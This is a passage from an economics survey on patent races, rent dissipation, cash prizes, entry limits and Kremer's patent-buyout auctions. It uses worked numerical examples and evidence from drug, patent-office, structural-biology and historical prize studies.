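A firm that has lost the first stage can only draw level by winning the second, and a level race is worth 25 to it. Its rival has 75 at stake, because winning again brings 100 and losing leaves a level race worth 25. So the trailing firm spends about 5, the leader spends about 14, and the leader wins that stage three times out of four. The two firms together spend 33 in the first stage, when they are level, and an average of 64 over the whole contest. That is more than the 50 they would spend on a single decisive stage, but well short of the prize of 100.

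Christopher Harris and John Vickers laid the groundwork for such models in 1987 by studying races to a set number of wins, like this one, and tugs-of-war, in which a firm must get a set number of wins ahead. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* that neither kind of contest uses up the whole prize, even though a longer contest gives spending more time to accumulate. Total spending stays below a fixed fraction of the prize, however many wins the rules require. Only the tally of wins matters in these contests, not their order, so an early win counts until the end. A leader can keep adding to its advantage until the trailing firm spends almost nothing, even when the finish is still far away.

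The result changes if the winner is the first firm to win a set number of stages in a row, so that one defeat wipes out the lead. As the required run gets longer, total spending approaches the full value of the prize. Deng and colleagues find that this happens only when the leader still has good reason to press on and the laggard always has a fair chance of reversing the lead. They suggest that competition over emerging technologies may meet both conditions. If so, rivals would waste the most in markets where any firm's lead is fragile.

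At the opposite extreme, a tiny head start makes everyone else drop out of the race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* explains why. Suppose experience raises a firm's discovery rate, and the research is profitable for one firm but not for two. If both stay in, the firm that started first will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. The later starter would still expect a loss at that point and would have to quit. It can foresee this, so it quits at once. Even a follower whose chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's will drop out, unless it has some chance of pulling ahead during the race. Only one firm then pays for the research, so no work is duplicated.

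Secrecy can keep more than one firm in such a race. If firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, a follower may overtake the leader before the leader can respond. As the delay shrinks to zero, only one firm stays in the race. Secrecy therefore increases competition here, whereas it reduces spending in Hinnosaar's contest. The effects differ because a leader here can still speed up when it sees a rival catching up, but Hinnosaar's early firms have already committed their budgets by the time the others see them.

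Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, examined a case between these extremes. They took Lee and Wilde's race, in which firms pay running costs until somebody wins, and added an intermediate result that each firm must reach before it can work on the final invention. While only one firm has that result, it always spends more than its rival. In most of their simulations, the leader sped up and the follower slowed down or quit. Falling behind never made a firm work harder in the simulations, although they showed that it could in theory. If the follower catches up, both firms work harder than at any earlier time, because the leader has more to lose and the follower has more to win.

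Followers were most likely to quit when the fixed costs of staying in the race were high or the prize was small. Discouragement limits the waste but doesn't remove it, because while both firms remain in the race, each spends more than would be best for the pair.

### Inventions worth more than the prize

Two firms racing for a patent may spend more on research than is best for the pair and still spend too little for everyone else, because inventors usually capture only part of what their inventions are worth. Competition for the prize may correct the shortfall.

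The size of this effect depends on how much of the invention's value the winner does not capture. In the earlier entry example, the prize and the invention's value to society were both 100, and nine firms entered when two would have been best. The table keeps the prize at 100, so nine firms still enter, but raises the value to society.

| Value to society | Best number of firms | Net benefit with that number | Net benefit with nine firms |
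|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 60 | 5 |
| 200 | 3 | 141 | 99 |
| 500 | 5 | 405 | 384 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 863 | 857 |
| 1,800 | 9 | 1,615 | 1,615 |

Nine is the best number only if the invention is worth between about 1,600 and 2,000 to society, or 16 to 20 times the prize. That ratio is specific to this example and is not an estimate for any industry. It would be much lower for inventions that take decades to reach, as Dasgupta and Stiglitz's threshold implies.

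The extra firms also matter less as the invention's value rises. At a value of 1,000, there are still two too many, but society loses only 6 out of more than 860 as a result. Nine firms are better than one once the invention is worth about 285, so a race can be wasteful and still be better than a single firm with no rivals.

Social returns to research seem to be about twice the private returns on average. A 2013 study by Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen, cited by Hopenhayn and Squintani, found that a firm's research helps others who learn from it more than it hurts rivals by taking their customers.

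If the invention in the table were worth twice the prize, nine firms would still be three times the ideal number. The comparison is loose because the study estimated returns on companies' research spending, not the value of single inventions.

Even where a larger reward would bring in the right amount of research, it may not direct that research to the right problems. Hopenhayn and Squintani assume a fixed number of researchers, so there can't be too much research overall, and let each choose a problem. Suppose one problem is worth 100 and another 60. A researcher working alone on either has a 50% chance of solving it, and two working on the same one have a 75% chance. The expected total value is 80 if they split up and 75 if they both work on the more valuable problem. Yet both choose the more valuable problem, because each expects to earn 37.5 there, half of the 75, and only 30 from working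 alone on the other.

Patents can't fix this, because they reward people for solving a problem and nobody owns a problem before it is solved. Doubling every prize would not change which problems researchers choose. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidising less profitable lines of research instead, perhaps with levies on patent profits.

### Looking for races among firms

In theory, a patent race can produce almost any amount of waste, and much depends on how firms behave. Evidence on their behavior is scarce because outsiders can easily see who won a patent but can seldom see who else was trying to win it.

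Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, found little sign that drug companies in a winner-take-all situation race one another to invest. They persuaded ten large companies to share internal data on individual research programmes, which let them compare what rivals spent on the same kind of drug. Company accounts don't reveal this.

That evidence comes from one industry, and other evidence from the same industry is more consistent with racing. *Cash breeds Success*, a study of American drug patents awarded between 1975 and 1999, found that a firm was more likely to win when it had more cash before the race and less likely when its rivals had more. This pattern doesn't show that the firms together spent too much, because it would also appear in a race with a sensible number of laboratories.

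Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, looked for races across the whole American patent system. The patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months, so a second firm may apply for a patent on the same invention without knowing that it has already lost. An examiner will then reject the overlapping claims, citing the earlier application. Thompson and Kuhn searched 4.2 million documents written by examiners for such rejections, and counted the two applications in a rejection as a race if they were filed within 18 months of each other.

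By this measure, 10–11% of patents were in races. The share in 2005 was almost 16% in computing, 13% in communications and 10% in semiconductors, but only 5% in biotechnology. The low figure for biotechnology is surprising because economists often use drugs as the typical case of a patent race. In IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation*, Thompson suggested that firms there may avoid races by buying competitors or leaving a field, since clinical trials are very expensive and a loser may get no patent. Computing patents may also cover smaller steps, so that more firms are ready to take the same one.

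Losers fared better than they do in the models. About 33% of them abandoned their applications, compared with roughly 12% of the winners. The other two-thirds of losers still got a patent, though a narrower one. Two firms rarely invent exactly the same thing, so the loser can often keep the parts that don't overlap. For example, Cardiac Pacemakers applied for a patent on a way of identifying heart events, and Pacesetter applied for a similar one eight months later. Both received patents, but Pacesetter had to give up some of what it had claimed.

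If the loser keeps something of value, the two firms are competing only for the difference between winning and losing. That difference is smaller than the patent's full value, so they should spend less.

Thompson and Kuhn studied the effects of winning a patent race by comparing winners and losers who filed within six months of each other. They argue that an attorney's illness could decide who files first over so short a period, so winners and losers should otherwise be much alike. Winners did 14% more follow-on research than losers, and their later work stayed closer to the original patent. A single race had no detectable effect on a company's profits or total research spending. Large companies enter many races and win about as many as they lose, so the effects tend to cancel out.

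Hong (2024) argues in *Beyond the finish line* that companies innovate more overall after losing a race than after winning one, because managers worry about the consequences for themselves. This need not contradict the finding about individual projects, since a company may drop the line of research in which it lost and put more effort into others.

The count of races misses every race in which one firm gave up before applying for a patent, as models of discouraged followers predict. It also includes firms that had the same idea but never knew they had a rival. Still, in many pairs both firms applied for a patent, so a small lead doesn't always end a race. Thompson and Kuhn read this as support for models in which firms build up knowledge that remains useful even if they lose. If they are right, some of the losers' spending was not wasted.

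### Scientists in a hurry

Scientists race for credit rather than patents. Their races are easier to study in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, because two teams working on the same protein are clearly after the same result. Journals also require researchers to deposit each structure in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which records dates and scores every structure for quality.

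Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the database to test whether competition makes scientists rush. They estimated each project's potential by predicting its citations from what was known about the protein beforehand. Projects at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points more likely to end up in a race than those at the 10th (a 60% increase). Scientists finished the high-potential projects more than two months sooner, and the quality of the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, a large difference.

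Important proteins might be harder to work on. To check whether this explained the poor quality, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that are meant to cover a wide variety of proteins and care less about publishing first. If difficulty alone were responsible, the link between high potential and low quality should have been just as strong in these groups' work. It was weaker, which suggests that competition was at least partly responsible.

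In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and varied its details at random. Those told that another team was probably working on it planned to finish in 11 months, while those told they almost certainly had no rival planned to take 17. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of quality control. Researchers in other sciences, from ecology to optics, also said they would finish sooner if they had a rival. These answers concern imaginary projects, but they fit the evidence from the database on real ones.

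Rushing does harm in this field mainly because the next team usually can't build on an unfinished result. A better structure normally requires a new crystal and a new experiment. Suppose a careful team would need a year. If it rushes and publishes a rough structure after six months, a second team must spend a full year producing the good one, so the same result takes 18 months of work instead of 12. Hill and Stein found that later work eventually recovered most of the lost quality. They put the cost of that repeated work at $2.3–6.6 billion since 1971, assuming $120,000 per structure, or $1.5–8.8 billion with a wider range of prices.

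This is probably the best available estimate of what racing costs a whole field. It covers the repair of rushed work but leaves out the money that losing teams spent on the original races and any benefit from having a rough structure several months earlier.

A companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), measured what scientists lose by coming second. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which at least two teams had deposited the same structure before any of them had published. About 5% of all projects were in such a race. The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning ones, so a loser collected about 44% of the pair's total. Most losers still published, though less often in leading journals.

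Structural biologists overestimated both the risk of being beaten to publication and the penalty for it. Asked about a hypothetical project that was ready for publication, they put the chance of a rival publishing first at 27%, when the database suggests about 3%. They also expected the loser to receive 59% fewer citations, which implies a gap between the two papers of about 42% of their combined citations. The actual gap is about 12%. Scientists may therefore be racing for a much smaller reward than they think, and better information could slow them down even if the reward stayed the same.

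### Contests in the laboratory

Experiments let economists set the size of the prize and observe every contestant's spending, which field studies can't do. In a typical contest experiment, each participant receives some money, can spend part of it on chances to win a prize, and keeps the rest. Surveys of these experiments report that people usually spend more than the equilibrium predicts. When four people compete for a prize of 100, the equilibrium predicts that they will spend 75 in total, so if each spends a third more than predicted, their total spending equals the prize.

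Hillman and Long point out that overspending requires emotion or error. People may overspend because they enjoy winning for its own sake, or because they misjudge their chances, as the structural biologists did. It is less clear that companies do the same, because they have more at stake and more time to calculate, and those that regularly overspend may run out of money.

Few experiments have reproduced a patent race with several stages. One that Thompson and Kuhn mention, published by Daniel Zizzo in 2002, had 36 participants and gave only limited support to Harris and Vickers's model. The claim that laggards give up therefore has less experimental support than the tendency to overspend in simple contests, which is well established.

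To calculate how much of the prize a real race used up, an economist would need to know the value of the prize, the spending of every contestant (including those who dropped out), and how much of that spending made success more likely or made it come sooner. None of the field studies described here has all of this information. Thompson and Kuhn had data on patent applications but not on the budgets behind them. Hill and Stein could estimate the cost of repeated experiments, but they couldn't put a price on the credit that scientists were competing for. So although economists have shown that racing is common in some fields and have measured costly duplication in at least one, they have no general rate of rent dissipation to apply to other races.

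## Cash prizes and limits on the number of contestants

A government or charity can promise a cash prize to whoever produces an invention, instead of a patent, and let anyone use the result. Competing manufacturers then sell the invention for about what it costs to make, so people who could not have afforded the patented version can buy it. Other inventors can also improve it at once. *Rewards versus Intellectual Property Rights* (Shavell and van Ypersele, 2001) recounts that James Watt refused to license improvements to his steam engine, and two rivals had to wait until his patent expired in 1800.

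Suppose an invention would be worth 200 to society if everyone could buy it at cost. If the demand curve is a straight line, a patent owner who charges the most profitable price earns 100 and buyers gain 50. The other 50 is lost because some people who would have bought at cost don't buy at the higher price, and a cash prize recovers this loss.

Between 1850 and 1875, many European economists opposed patents, and some proposed government rewards instead. Holland repealed its patent law in 1869. John Stuart Mill defended patents because a patent "leaves nothing to anyone's discretion" and earns the inventor more if the invention is more useful. Under a prize system, somebody has to decide how much an invention deserves and may judge badly or give in to lobbying.

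### What the sponsor has to know

In *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, Wright (1983) compared patents and prizes with research contracts, under which a sponsor pays laboratories whether or not they succeed. The best choice depends on what the sponsor knows, as the online guide *Prizes vs Patents* explains. According to Shavell and van Ypersele, Wright was the first to model inventors who know more than the government, and found that prizes do better than patents if the government's information is good enough.

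Patents have an advantage when only the inventor can tell a valuable project from a poor one, because a patent on a poor invention earns little. Contracts suit a sponsor that knows how much research it wants, because it can hire the right number of laboratories, though it then has to check that they do the work.

For example, suppose a project costs 90 and is certain to succeed. The result is equally likely to be worth 20 or 200 to society, and only the inventor knows which. A patent would earn the inventor half of that value, so the inventor goes ahead only with the valuable project. Monopoly pricing cuts its benefit to society from 200 to 150, which leaves 60 after research costs, or 30 on average over the two cases. A cash prize of just over 90 makes the invention free to use, but the inventor will go ahead in either case to collect it, and the average gain falls to 20. A sponsor that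 could recognise the valuable project and reward only that one would raise the average to 55.

Shavell and van Ypersele likewise find that either system can be better, using a more general model with one potential inventor. The best fixed prize in their model equals the invention's average value to society.

A sponsor can do better still by basing the payment on how well the invention sells. It then needs to know only as much after the sales as the inventor knew before starting, and inventors are often unsure at that stage. A formula based on sales also leaves officials less discretion, which partly answers Mill's objection. But if the reward for each pill sold exceeds the cost of making it, the inventor can profit by buying its own pills, so the government would have to police purchases. Auctioning the patent could also help a sponsor estimate its value.

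In *Prices versus Prizes*, Spulber (2014) rejects the argument that losses from monopoly pricing justify government prizes and stresses that market prices for inventions give inventors useful signals.

Shavell and van Ypersele also consider letting inventors choose between a prize and a patent. If the prize is slightly more than the least valuable patent would earn, only inventors whose patents would earn the least will take it. They will do about the same research as before, but everyone can use the result. In their model, offering this choice is always better than offering patents alone.

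### A smaller prize for a smaller race

Several firms may race for a cash prize as they would for a patent. Shavell and van Ypersele accept that such races can cause too much research under either system, and that they lower the optimal prize. The earlier entry example shows how large the reduction can be. In that race, each of n firms spends 10 and expects a payoff with a present value of 0.1/(0.1n + 0.05) times the prize, so the nth firm enters once the prize reaches 10n + 5. The table assumes that the invention is worth 100 to society.

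| Cash prize | Firms that enter | Total spending | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 to just under 25 | 1 | 10 | 57 |
| 25 to just under 35 | 2 | 20 | 60 |
| 35 to just under 45 | 3 | 30 | 56 |
| 45 to just under 55 | 4 | 40 | 49 |
| 95 to just under 105 | 9 | 90 | 5 |

A prize from 25 to just under 35 draws two firms, the number a planner would choose. A prize of 100, the invention's full value, would be right for a single inventor but draws nine firms into a race.

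With a prize of 25, which has a present value of 20, the two firms together spend 20 trying to win. Their spending fully dissipates the rent, but none of it is wasted, because it is worth having both firms in the race. The sponsor has offered no more than it needed to attract them both.

A cash prize avoids monopoly pricing, and its size can be set to attract the best number of firms. For the invention that is worth 200 when free to use and earns its patent owner 100, a patent that never expires draws nine firms, and society gains 52 after research costs. A cash prize of 100 draws the same nine firms but raises the gain to 99 by removing monopoly pricing. A prize of 35 draws three firms, the best number for an invention of this value, and raises the gain to 141.

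The best prize rises much more slowly than the invention's value. For an invention worth 1,000 to society, the planner wants only seven firms, and a prize of 75 draws them. Misjudging the value may therefore do little harm. A sponsor that thinks an invention is worth 200 when it is worth 100 might offer 35 instead of 25, which would draw one firm too many and cost society about 4. Misjudging the cost of research is more dangerous. If each firm had to spend 20 instead of 10, none would enter for a prize below 30, so a sponsor offering 25 would get no invention.

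Firms also have to believe that the sponsor will pay. In 1714 the British government offered £20,000 for a way to measure longitude at sea. John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s but did not receive his final payment until 1773, after a bitter dispute over the conditions. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) recounts the dispute. If firms think that a sponsor offering 30 is as likely to refuse as to pay, the offer is worth only 15 to them and draws one firm instead of two.

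Shavell and van Ypersele point out that a sponsor that pays too little is less of a problem for inventors who can choose a patent instead. But a small prize reduces entry only if it replaces the patent. If the winner can still choose a patent worth 100, it will turn down a prize of 30, so nine firms will enter as before.

### Admitting only two

A sponsor can also limit the number of firms directly. In the entry example, two firms competing for a prize of 100 do the same research as two firms attracted by a prize of 25. But each can expect a profit of 30, which gives every firm a reason to lobby for a place. Lobbying for the two places could use up as much as 60, the whole net benefit of the invention. The sponsor can avoid this by selling the places. If identical firms bid for them, each place should sell for about 30, and the payments only transfer money from the firms to the sponsor.

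Limiting entry doesn't stop the chosen firms from spending too much. In the square-root version of Loury's model, two firms competing for a prize of 100 spend 12 each, although 5 each would be best for the pair. Reducing the prize to about 43 would make each spend 5. But in this version firms never stop joining, however small the prize, so the sponsor has to control both the prize and the number of firms.

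In 1995 Curtis Taylor studied limited entry in a research tournament, where the prize goes to the best result at a deadline rather than the first success. In his model, identical firms pay a fixed cost for each attempt, and each attempt produces a design of random quality. Firms know the odds but can't see one another's results. A firm's best plan is to keep trying until it has a design above a certain standard. Taylor proved that a sponsor can obtain the efficient amount of research by limiting the number of firms and charging each an entry fee (Fullerton, Linster and colleagues, *Acquisition Reform*, 1999).

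Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), in *Search Contests*, show why a contest with fewer firms can produce a better design for the same total spending. They first let firms make as many attempts as they like, and total spending then equals the prize on average, however many firms compete. Suppose the prize is 100 and each attempt costs 1. If two firms compete, each will keep trying until it has a design in the top 2%, which takes 50 attempts on average. If ten compete, each will stop once it has a design in the top 10%, which takes ten attempts on average. The winning design is on average 0.7% from the top with two firms and 0.9% from the top with ten.

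Limiting a contest to two firms can lose its advantage when each has time for only a few attempts. If a rare design is also far better than an ordinary one, admitting more firms to get more attempts can be worthwhile. Ozdenoren and Erkurt cite the American programme that funded several COVID-19 vaccine candidates at once. They also correct Taylor's claim that firms always lower their standards when they have more rivals. If attempts are cheap but limited in number, an extra rival can make firms hold out for better designs, because a fairly good one is less likely to win.

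In *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, Fullerton and McAfee (1999) let firms differ in ability and found that two contestants are best in a large class of contests. The sponsor then has to find the two most capable firms, and an ordinary auction may not identify them. In the standard contest with a prize of 100, a firm can expect to gain 44 against a rival half as efficient as itself, 25 against an equal and 11 against a rival twice as efficient. A strong firm that expects a strong rival may therefore bid no more than a weaker firm that expects a weak one. Fullerton and McAfee instead proposed an auction in which every bidder pays, including those who don't win a place.

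The best number of contestants also depends on what the sponsor wants. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a sponsor that can rank applicants by ability before admitting any. To maximise the highest effort by any single contestant, the sponsor should admit two and pay only the winner. To maximise total effort, it may need to admit more contestants and divide the money among several winners, but it should never admit more than about 32% of a very large field. When society needs an invention only once, however, total effort uses up resources, and a sponsor has no reason to maximise it.

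In *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti examined 755 programming contests with 2,775 contestants and random assignment. Most contestants did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. This supports Fullerton and McAfee's emphasis on choosing able contestants, but also suggests that very able contestants may not need a small field to perform well.

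Fullerton and colleagues tested Taylor's model with 103 students, who paid to draw random numbers and won a prize if they had the highest number in their group. The students' behaviour varied a good deal, but most seemed to follow a stopping rule, and average behaviour was close to the predictions. The main exception was a long tournament with many players, in which the heaviest spenders had time to more than make up for those who spent little. A sponsor that can't rely on firms to calculate correctly therefore has another reason to keep tournaments small and short.

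### A century of prizes for farm machinery

The Royal Agricultural Society of England ran contests for farm machinery at its annual shows, generally announcing the prizes a year in advance. Brunt and colleagues collected records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards between 1839 and 1939. Doubling the prize money for a type of machinery was associated with only 7% more entrants. Doubling the number of cash prizes while keeping their average value the same was associated with 23% more.

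In the entry example, doubling the prize from 50 to 100 raises the number of firms from four to nine. Entry at the shows probably responded much less to cash prizes because cash was only a small part of what a winner gained. The average cash prize was about a third of the price of a single winning machine, but the winner could use the society's approval to advertise every machine it sold. If cash makes up a tenth of the total reward, doubling the cash raises the total by only a tenth.

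Prizes may also have encouraged invention. From 1856 to 1872 the society rotated its prizes among three groups of machinery, so it could not just favour fields where inventors were already busy. In those years, each extra medal was associated with about 8% more patents for that type of machinery, and doubling the prize money with less than 1% more. Over the whole century, Brunt and colleagues found no clear effect on patents. In the version published in 2012, they also accept that part of the increase came from inventors who moved from other work. Because contestants could keep their patents, these results show the effect of adding prizes to a patent system, not of replacing patents with prizes.

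The society did not always award the prizes it had announced, but its engineers tested machines in working conditions, and the judges published detailed reports. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal for a machine that binds sheaves of grain because no entry worked well enough, but they kept the contest open and gave the medal to an improved machine the following year. Careful judging was expensive, and by 1878 the trials cost about £2,000 a year.

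Twenty-six teams competed for the $10 million X Prize for suborbital spaceflight, awarded in 2004, and together they spent more than $100 million, far more than the cash prize could explain. Some may have misjudged their chances, but publicity and future business could also have made winning worth much more than the cash. Where such benefits are large, even a small cash prize can start an expensive race, and a sponsor that wants to contain the spending may have to limit the number of teams.

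## Patent buyouts

In a patent buyout, a government buys the patent on an invention and lets everyone use it. The sponsor of a cash prize has to guess what an invention will be worth before anyone has made it, whereas a government buying a patent can wait until the invention exists. The main difficulty is setting the price. *Patent Buyouts* (Kremer, 1998) proposed using bids from other firms in the industry, which should know something about what a finished invention could earn.

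### How the auction works

Kremer's scheme has five steps:

1. An inventor who is willing to sell a patent pays for an auction.
2. Other firms submit sealed bids.
3. The government uses the bids to estimate the patent's private value, multiplies this by a fixed markup and offers the inventor the result.
4. The inventor accepts the offer or keeps the patent.
5. If the inventor accepts, the government usually lets everyone use the invention. In a few cases, chosen at random, it sells the patent to the highest bidder for the second-highest bid.

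The random sales give firms a reason to bid what a patent is worth to them. If the government put every patent it bought in the public domain, bidders would never have to pay, so they could bid any amount. When any auction may end in a real sale, a firm that bids more than the patent is worth to it risks paying too much. A firm gains nothing by bidding less than that, because its bid affects only whether it wins, not the price it pays.

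Kremer suggested basing the offer on the third-highest bid, so that one reckless bidder can't set the price. Suppose this bid is 80, and past auctions suggest that patents are usually worth 1.25 times the third-highest bid. The government would estimate the private value at 100 and, if the markup is two, offer twice that, or 200.

The right to refuse protects inventors from low offers, though not from a buyer that breaks its word. In 1802 Eli Whitney, the inventor of the cotton gin, sold his rights in South Carolina to the state for $50,000. A year later the state stopped paying, sued to recover what it had already paid and had him arrested. The legislature reversed its decision in 1804.

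### Why the government adds a markup

A patent's private value leaves out what buyers gain and what other researchers learn from the invention. The markup is meant to reward the inventor for these benefits too. Kremer concluded from studies of industrial research that social returns were at least twice private returns. Free use would also bring in buyers who could not afford the monopoly price, and Kremer estimated that this would raise the ratio of social to private returns to 2.5.

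Kremer then guessed that a quarter of research spending goes to wasteful copies of existing products. One study had found that competitors imitated 60% of a sample of patented inventions within four years, at an average of about two-thirds of the original cost. If only the other three-quarters of spending produces the benefits, the ratio for original research rises to 3.33. Kremer generally used the more cautious figure of two.

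The markup also makes inventors more willing to sell. Suppose bidders know only that a patent is worth between 50 and 150, while the inventor knows its exact value. Without a markup, if firms bid 100, the inventor will sell only if the patent is worth less than 100. Patents for sale would then be worth 75 on average, so firms would lower their bids to 75. That would drive away more inventors, and bids would keep falling to 50. With a markup of two, bids of 100 produce an offer of 200, which every inventor accepts. Firms can then safely bid 100, the average value of all the patents.

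Kremer thought medicines were the best place to start patent buyouts. They are usually cheap to copy, and the trials that regulators require give bidders good information. Once anyone can make a medicine, however, companies have little reason to test it for new uses that they can't patent.

### The French purchase of photography

Kremer's main historical example is the daguerreotype, an early form of photography that Louis Daguerre developed in France. Daguerre tried to sell the instructions to a single buyer for 200,000 francs, or to at least 100 subscribers for 1,000 francs each, but failed. In 1839 the French government agreed to pay him 6,000 francs a year for life, in return for both the process and the secret of his Diorama, a kind of painted light show. It also promised 4,000 francs a year to the son of his late partner, Nicéphore Niépce. Half of each pension would pass to the recipient's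 widow. Daguerre's *History and Practice of Photogenic Drawing* (1839) reprints the bill and the speeches for it. The physicist François Arago, a member of parliament, had tested the process and vouched for the written instructions.

The government then let everyone use the process, except in England, where Daguerre's patent remained in force. Within months, publishers had translated his manual into a dozen languages, and other inventors soon improved the lenses and the chemistry.

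Kremer calls France's purchase of the photographic process a patent buyout, but France bought a secret method, not a patent. In *Bill Presented to the Chamber of Deputies, France*, the interior minister, Duchatel, said that no patent could protect the invention because anybody who learned the method could use it. The government negotiated the price after the research was finished, without an auction or markup. The purchase therefore provides some evidence that free access helps an invention spread, but almost none about the auction Kremer proposes or about how buyouts affect research. The evidence on spread is also limited because, as Kremer notes, nobody knows how quickly photography would have spread without the purchase.

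Daguerre also had near-rivals. According to the Western Australian Museum, Hippolyte Bayard exhibited photographs on paper in June 1839, before Daguerre's method was public. In England, William Fox Talbot had independently developed another process, which he patented in 1841. The French agreement paid neither of them. Talbot charged high fees, and most photographers chose Daguerre's free process, although photography later returned to Talbot's method of making prints from negatives. Kremer warns that freeing one invention can lead people to neglect a better one that is still under patent.

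### A bigger prize draws a bigger race

A buyout ends monopoly pricing, but it still pays only the firm that gets the patent. If firms expect the government to pay a markup, they race for a larger prize. In the earlier entry example, each firm spends 10 on research. Suppose again that the invention is worth 200 to society if free to use, and that the patent is worth 100 to its owner. The table leaves out the few patents that go to bidders.

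| Reward | Payment to the winner | Firms that enter | Total spending | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent that never expires | 100 | 9 | 90 | 52 |
| Buyout without a markup | 100 | 9 | 90 | 99 |
| Buyout with a markup of two | 200 | 19 | 190 | 5 |

With the markup, the winner receives the invention's full social value, but society does worse than under the patent because the ten extra firms spend 100 to bring the invention forward by about seven months, which is worth only 5. Doubling the payment would be worthwhile here only if the invention were worth more than about 3,700 to society, or 37 times what the patent earns.

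A larger prize makes more sense when the research is expensive. If each firm had to spend 90 instead of 10, no firm would enter for a patent worth 100. A buyout at 200 would attract one firm, and society would gain 43.

The case for a markup is also stronger when research is slow. Suppose each firm again spends 10, but its discovery rate is 0.01 a year instead of 0.1. A payment of 100 draws five firms and a payment of 200 draws 15. The extra ten firms are worth having if the invention's value to society is more than 400, or four times the patent's private value. That ratio is much closer to Kremer's estimates of 2 to 3.33, though still above them.

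Kremer recognised that patent races could make one firm's research harmful to others. But the available evidence suggested that researchers usually help one another more than they hurt one another. For this, Kremer relied partly on Cockburn and Henderson's work on drug companies. The evidence supports a larger reward on average. However, a fixed markup raises the reward by the same proportion for an invention that is almost within reach as for a difficult one.

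A government also cannot easily shrink a patent race by offering less for patents, because inventors can keep them. Even an offer equal to the estimated private value may fail, because without a markup, bidders expect inventors to offer only the worst patents.

### When rivals have competing patents

Putting one patent in the public domain can destroy most of the value of another. Kremer's example is a pair of antidepressants, Prozac and Zoloft. If every manufacturer could sell Zoloft for about what it costs to make, the owner of the Prozac patent could no longer charge much more than that. Bidders would foresee this and offer less for the Prozac patent.

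Suppose each of two competing drug patents is worth 40 if both stay in private hands, but only 5 if the other is in the public domain. The government puts each patent in the public domain with a probability of 90 percent, drawing separately for each drug. A firm that wins one patent will then probably compete with an unpatented drug, so it bids only 8.5. If the government offers twice the bid, each inventor would be offered 17.

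Kremer's solution is to auction the patents separately but make one random draw for both, so that the government either puts both in the public domain or sells both. A winning bidder then never has to compete with an unpatented version of the other drug, so firms bid 40 for each patent. The government offers each inventor 80, or 160 in all. If there were only one drug and its patent were worth 100, the offer would be 200. The inventors thus share the reward much as they would have shared the market, and the second drug doesn't double the government's bill.

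Officials would not have to decide which drugs compete, because the owner of an older patent could ask to join the auction of any newer one, and a joint draw for two unrelated patents would do no harm. The rule works less well for durable goods, because customers may put off buying a machine if they expect a similar one to come off patent soon.

The joint draw protects the older patent's owner only if that patent is still privately owned. If the government has already put the first drug's patent in the public domain, the second inventor's patent is worth 5 and the government offers 10 for it. Kremer wanted buyouts to discourage copies in this way, but the same thing would happen to a laboratory that started at the same time as the winner and finished a few months later. In the American patent races that Thompson and Kuhn studied, most losers still received a narrower patent. An early buyout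 could make such a patent almost worthless, which would raise the stakes of coming first.

Kremer suggests the government might wait several years before buying a patent, so that it could cap the price at a multiple of the patent's yearly revenue. Bidders could also judge the patent's value better by then. A long enough delay would let rivals who were close behind finish and ask for a joint draw, but customers would pay monopoly prices in the meantime.

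Patents that are useful mainly in combination cause the opposite problem. Suppose two patents are worth 10 each alone but 100 together. Once the government frees one, the other is worth 90. If bidders expect the government to free both, each inventor could receive about 180, so the government would pay 360 for a pair worth perhaps 200 to society. Inventors could exploit this by splitting one invention into several patents. Kremer therefore proposes that the government buy such patents only as a set, or buy only one owner's patents if the owners can't agree.

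### Faked bids and faked sales

An inventor has a strong reason to bribe bidders. Suppose a patent is worth 100 and the government offers twice the third-highest bid. If three accomplices each bid 150, the offer rises from 200 to 300. If the government sells one patent in ten, the accomplices face only a 10% chance of overpaying by 50, so they and the inventor gain 100 at an expected cost of 5.

Basing the price on the third-highest bid at least forces the inventor to bribe three firms instead of one. Kremer would also forbid inventors to buy their patents back and require bidders to reveal any links to them. If officials suspected a bidder, they could cut the markup to almost nothing and make that bidder buy the patent at the price it bid. They could also cap the payment according to how much of the drug people used after the buyout.

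Kremer argues that some collusion would be tolerable, because overpaying an inventor doesn't in itself use up resources. If collusion raised prices by half, the government could lower the markup from three to two. But in a race, firms that expect an inflated payment will spend more to win it. In the entry example, an offer of 300 would attract 29 firms.

Firms could also keep bids too low by bidding as a group. *Patent Auctions and Bidding Coalitions* finds that groups of buyers in patent auctions tend to grow so large that they reduce the seller's revenue, and that limiting their size helps.

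In *Prizes and Patents*, Chari, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2010) found that the best way to reward inventors depends on how easily they can fake the information a government uses to set rewards. If they can't fake it, cash prizes alone work best, since the government can pay for good inventions without allowing a monopoly. If inventors can secretly bribe their competitors without limit, the information is useless and only patents work.

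When inventors can fake quality at a cost, the best reward may combine a prize with a patent. Suppose good research costs 90 and making a worthless invention look good costs 30. A prize above 30 would make fraud profitable, so in a simple version of the model the government pays 30 and lets the inventor earn the other 60 from a patent. Chari and colleagues say inventors could manipulate Kremer's scheme, but they leave races between inventors to future work.

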